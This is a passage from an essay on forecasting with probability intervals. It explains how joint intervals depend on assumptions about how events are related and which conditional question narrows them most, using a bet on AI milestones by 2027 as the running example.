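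That result is a good reason not to replace 0.83 with "likely", but it doesn't show that intervals are a mistake. An honest interval leaves out only distinctions the forecaster can't make, so it doesn't lose information the way rounding does. A good record on single events also doesn't show that a forecaster can judge how those events are related. She might be excellent on each of the ten tasks and still get the bet badly wrong by assuming independence.

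She can publish both a single probability and an interval. A single probability for the bet, such as Metaculus's 14.5%, can be scored with a Brier score, and the interval can show readers how much that probability depends on her assumptions. If she gives 0.8 for the bet and an interval of [0.38, 0.93], readers can see that a modest change in her views could move the probability to the other side of 0.91. But she would need to explain how she chose 0.8, because it could otherwise rest on an unstated assumption about dependence.

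### Which question should she ask next?

In the running example, the joint interval for A and B is [0, 0.70] under unknown dependence. Suppose the forecaster has time to find the exact answer to one question. The table shows how wide the joint interval could still be, depending on the answer.

| Question | Width of the joint interval afterward |
|---|---|
| How likely is A? | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| How likely is B? | 0.30 to 0.50 |
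| How likely is B if A arrives? | At most 0.26 |

If she answers $c$ to the third question, the joint interval runs from $0.5c$ to the smaller of $0.8c$ and 0.7. The conditional question therefore narrows the interval more than either of the others, whatever the answers are. Asking directly for the chance of both would narrow it further if she could answer reliably, but people who find that hard may find it easier to imagine A arriving and then consider B.

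With many milestones, a full chain needs a separate conditional forecast at every step, so a question about a common factor may be more efficient. In the less certain version of the earlier five-milestone model, each milestone has a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 if progress is fast and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is slow, and the chance of fast progress is 0.4 to 0.7. The joint interval for all five is [0.18, 0.54].

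Learning that the chance of fast progress is exactly 0.55 would narrow the joint interval to [0.24, 0.43]. Learning that each milestone has a probability of exactly 0.9 under fast progress would help about as much, giving [0.24, 0.42]. Learning the exact probability of each milestone under slow progress would leave the interval almost unchanged, because all five milestones rarely arrive when progress is slow. She can find this out before doing any research by fixing one input at a time and recalculating.

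The question that narrows the interval most isn't always the most useful one for a decision. If a ticket on both A and B costs 0.75, she already knows not to buy it, because her ceiling is 0.70, and she doesn't need to ask anything else. If it costs 0.40, knowing the chance of B given A is enough to decide when that chance is above 0.8 or below 0.5. Otherwise, she also needs a better estimate for A.

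Refining the forecast for the film task would help very little with the Marcus–Brundage bet. Replacing its interval of [0.7, 0.9] with exactly 0.8 changes the joint interval under unknown dependence from [0, 1] to [0.03, 1]. In the model where each task has a probability of 0.95 under fast progress and 0.45 under slow progress, Brundage's side is worth taking only if the chance of fast progress is above about 0.92. The forecaster therefore needs to know only whether the chance is above that threshold.

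She could also ask how likely AI is to produce at least one of the Pulitzer-caliber book, the Oscar-caliber screenplay and the Nobel-caliber discovery by the end of 2027, because Brundage can't win without one of them. If her upper probability is below 0.91, she can turn down his side of the bet without studying the other seven tasks.
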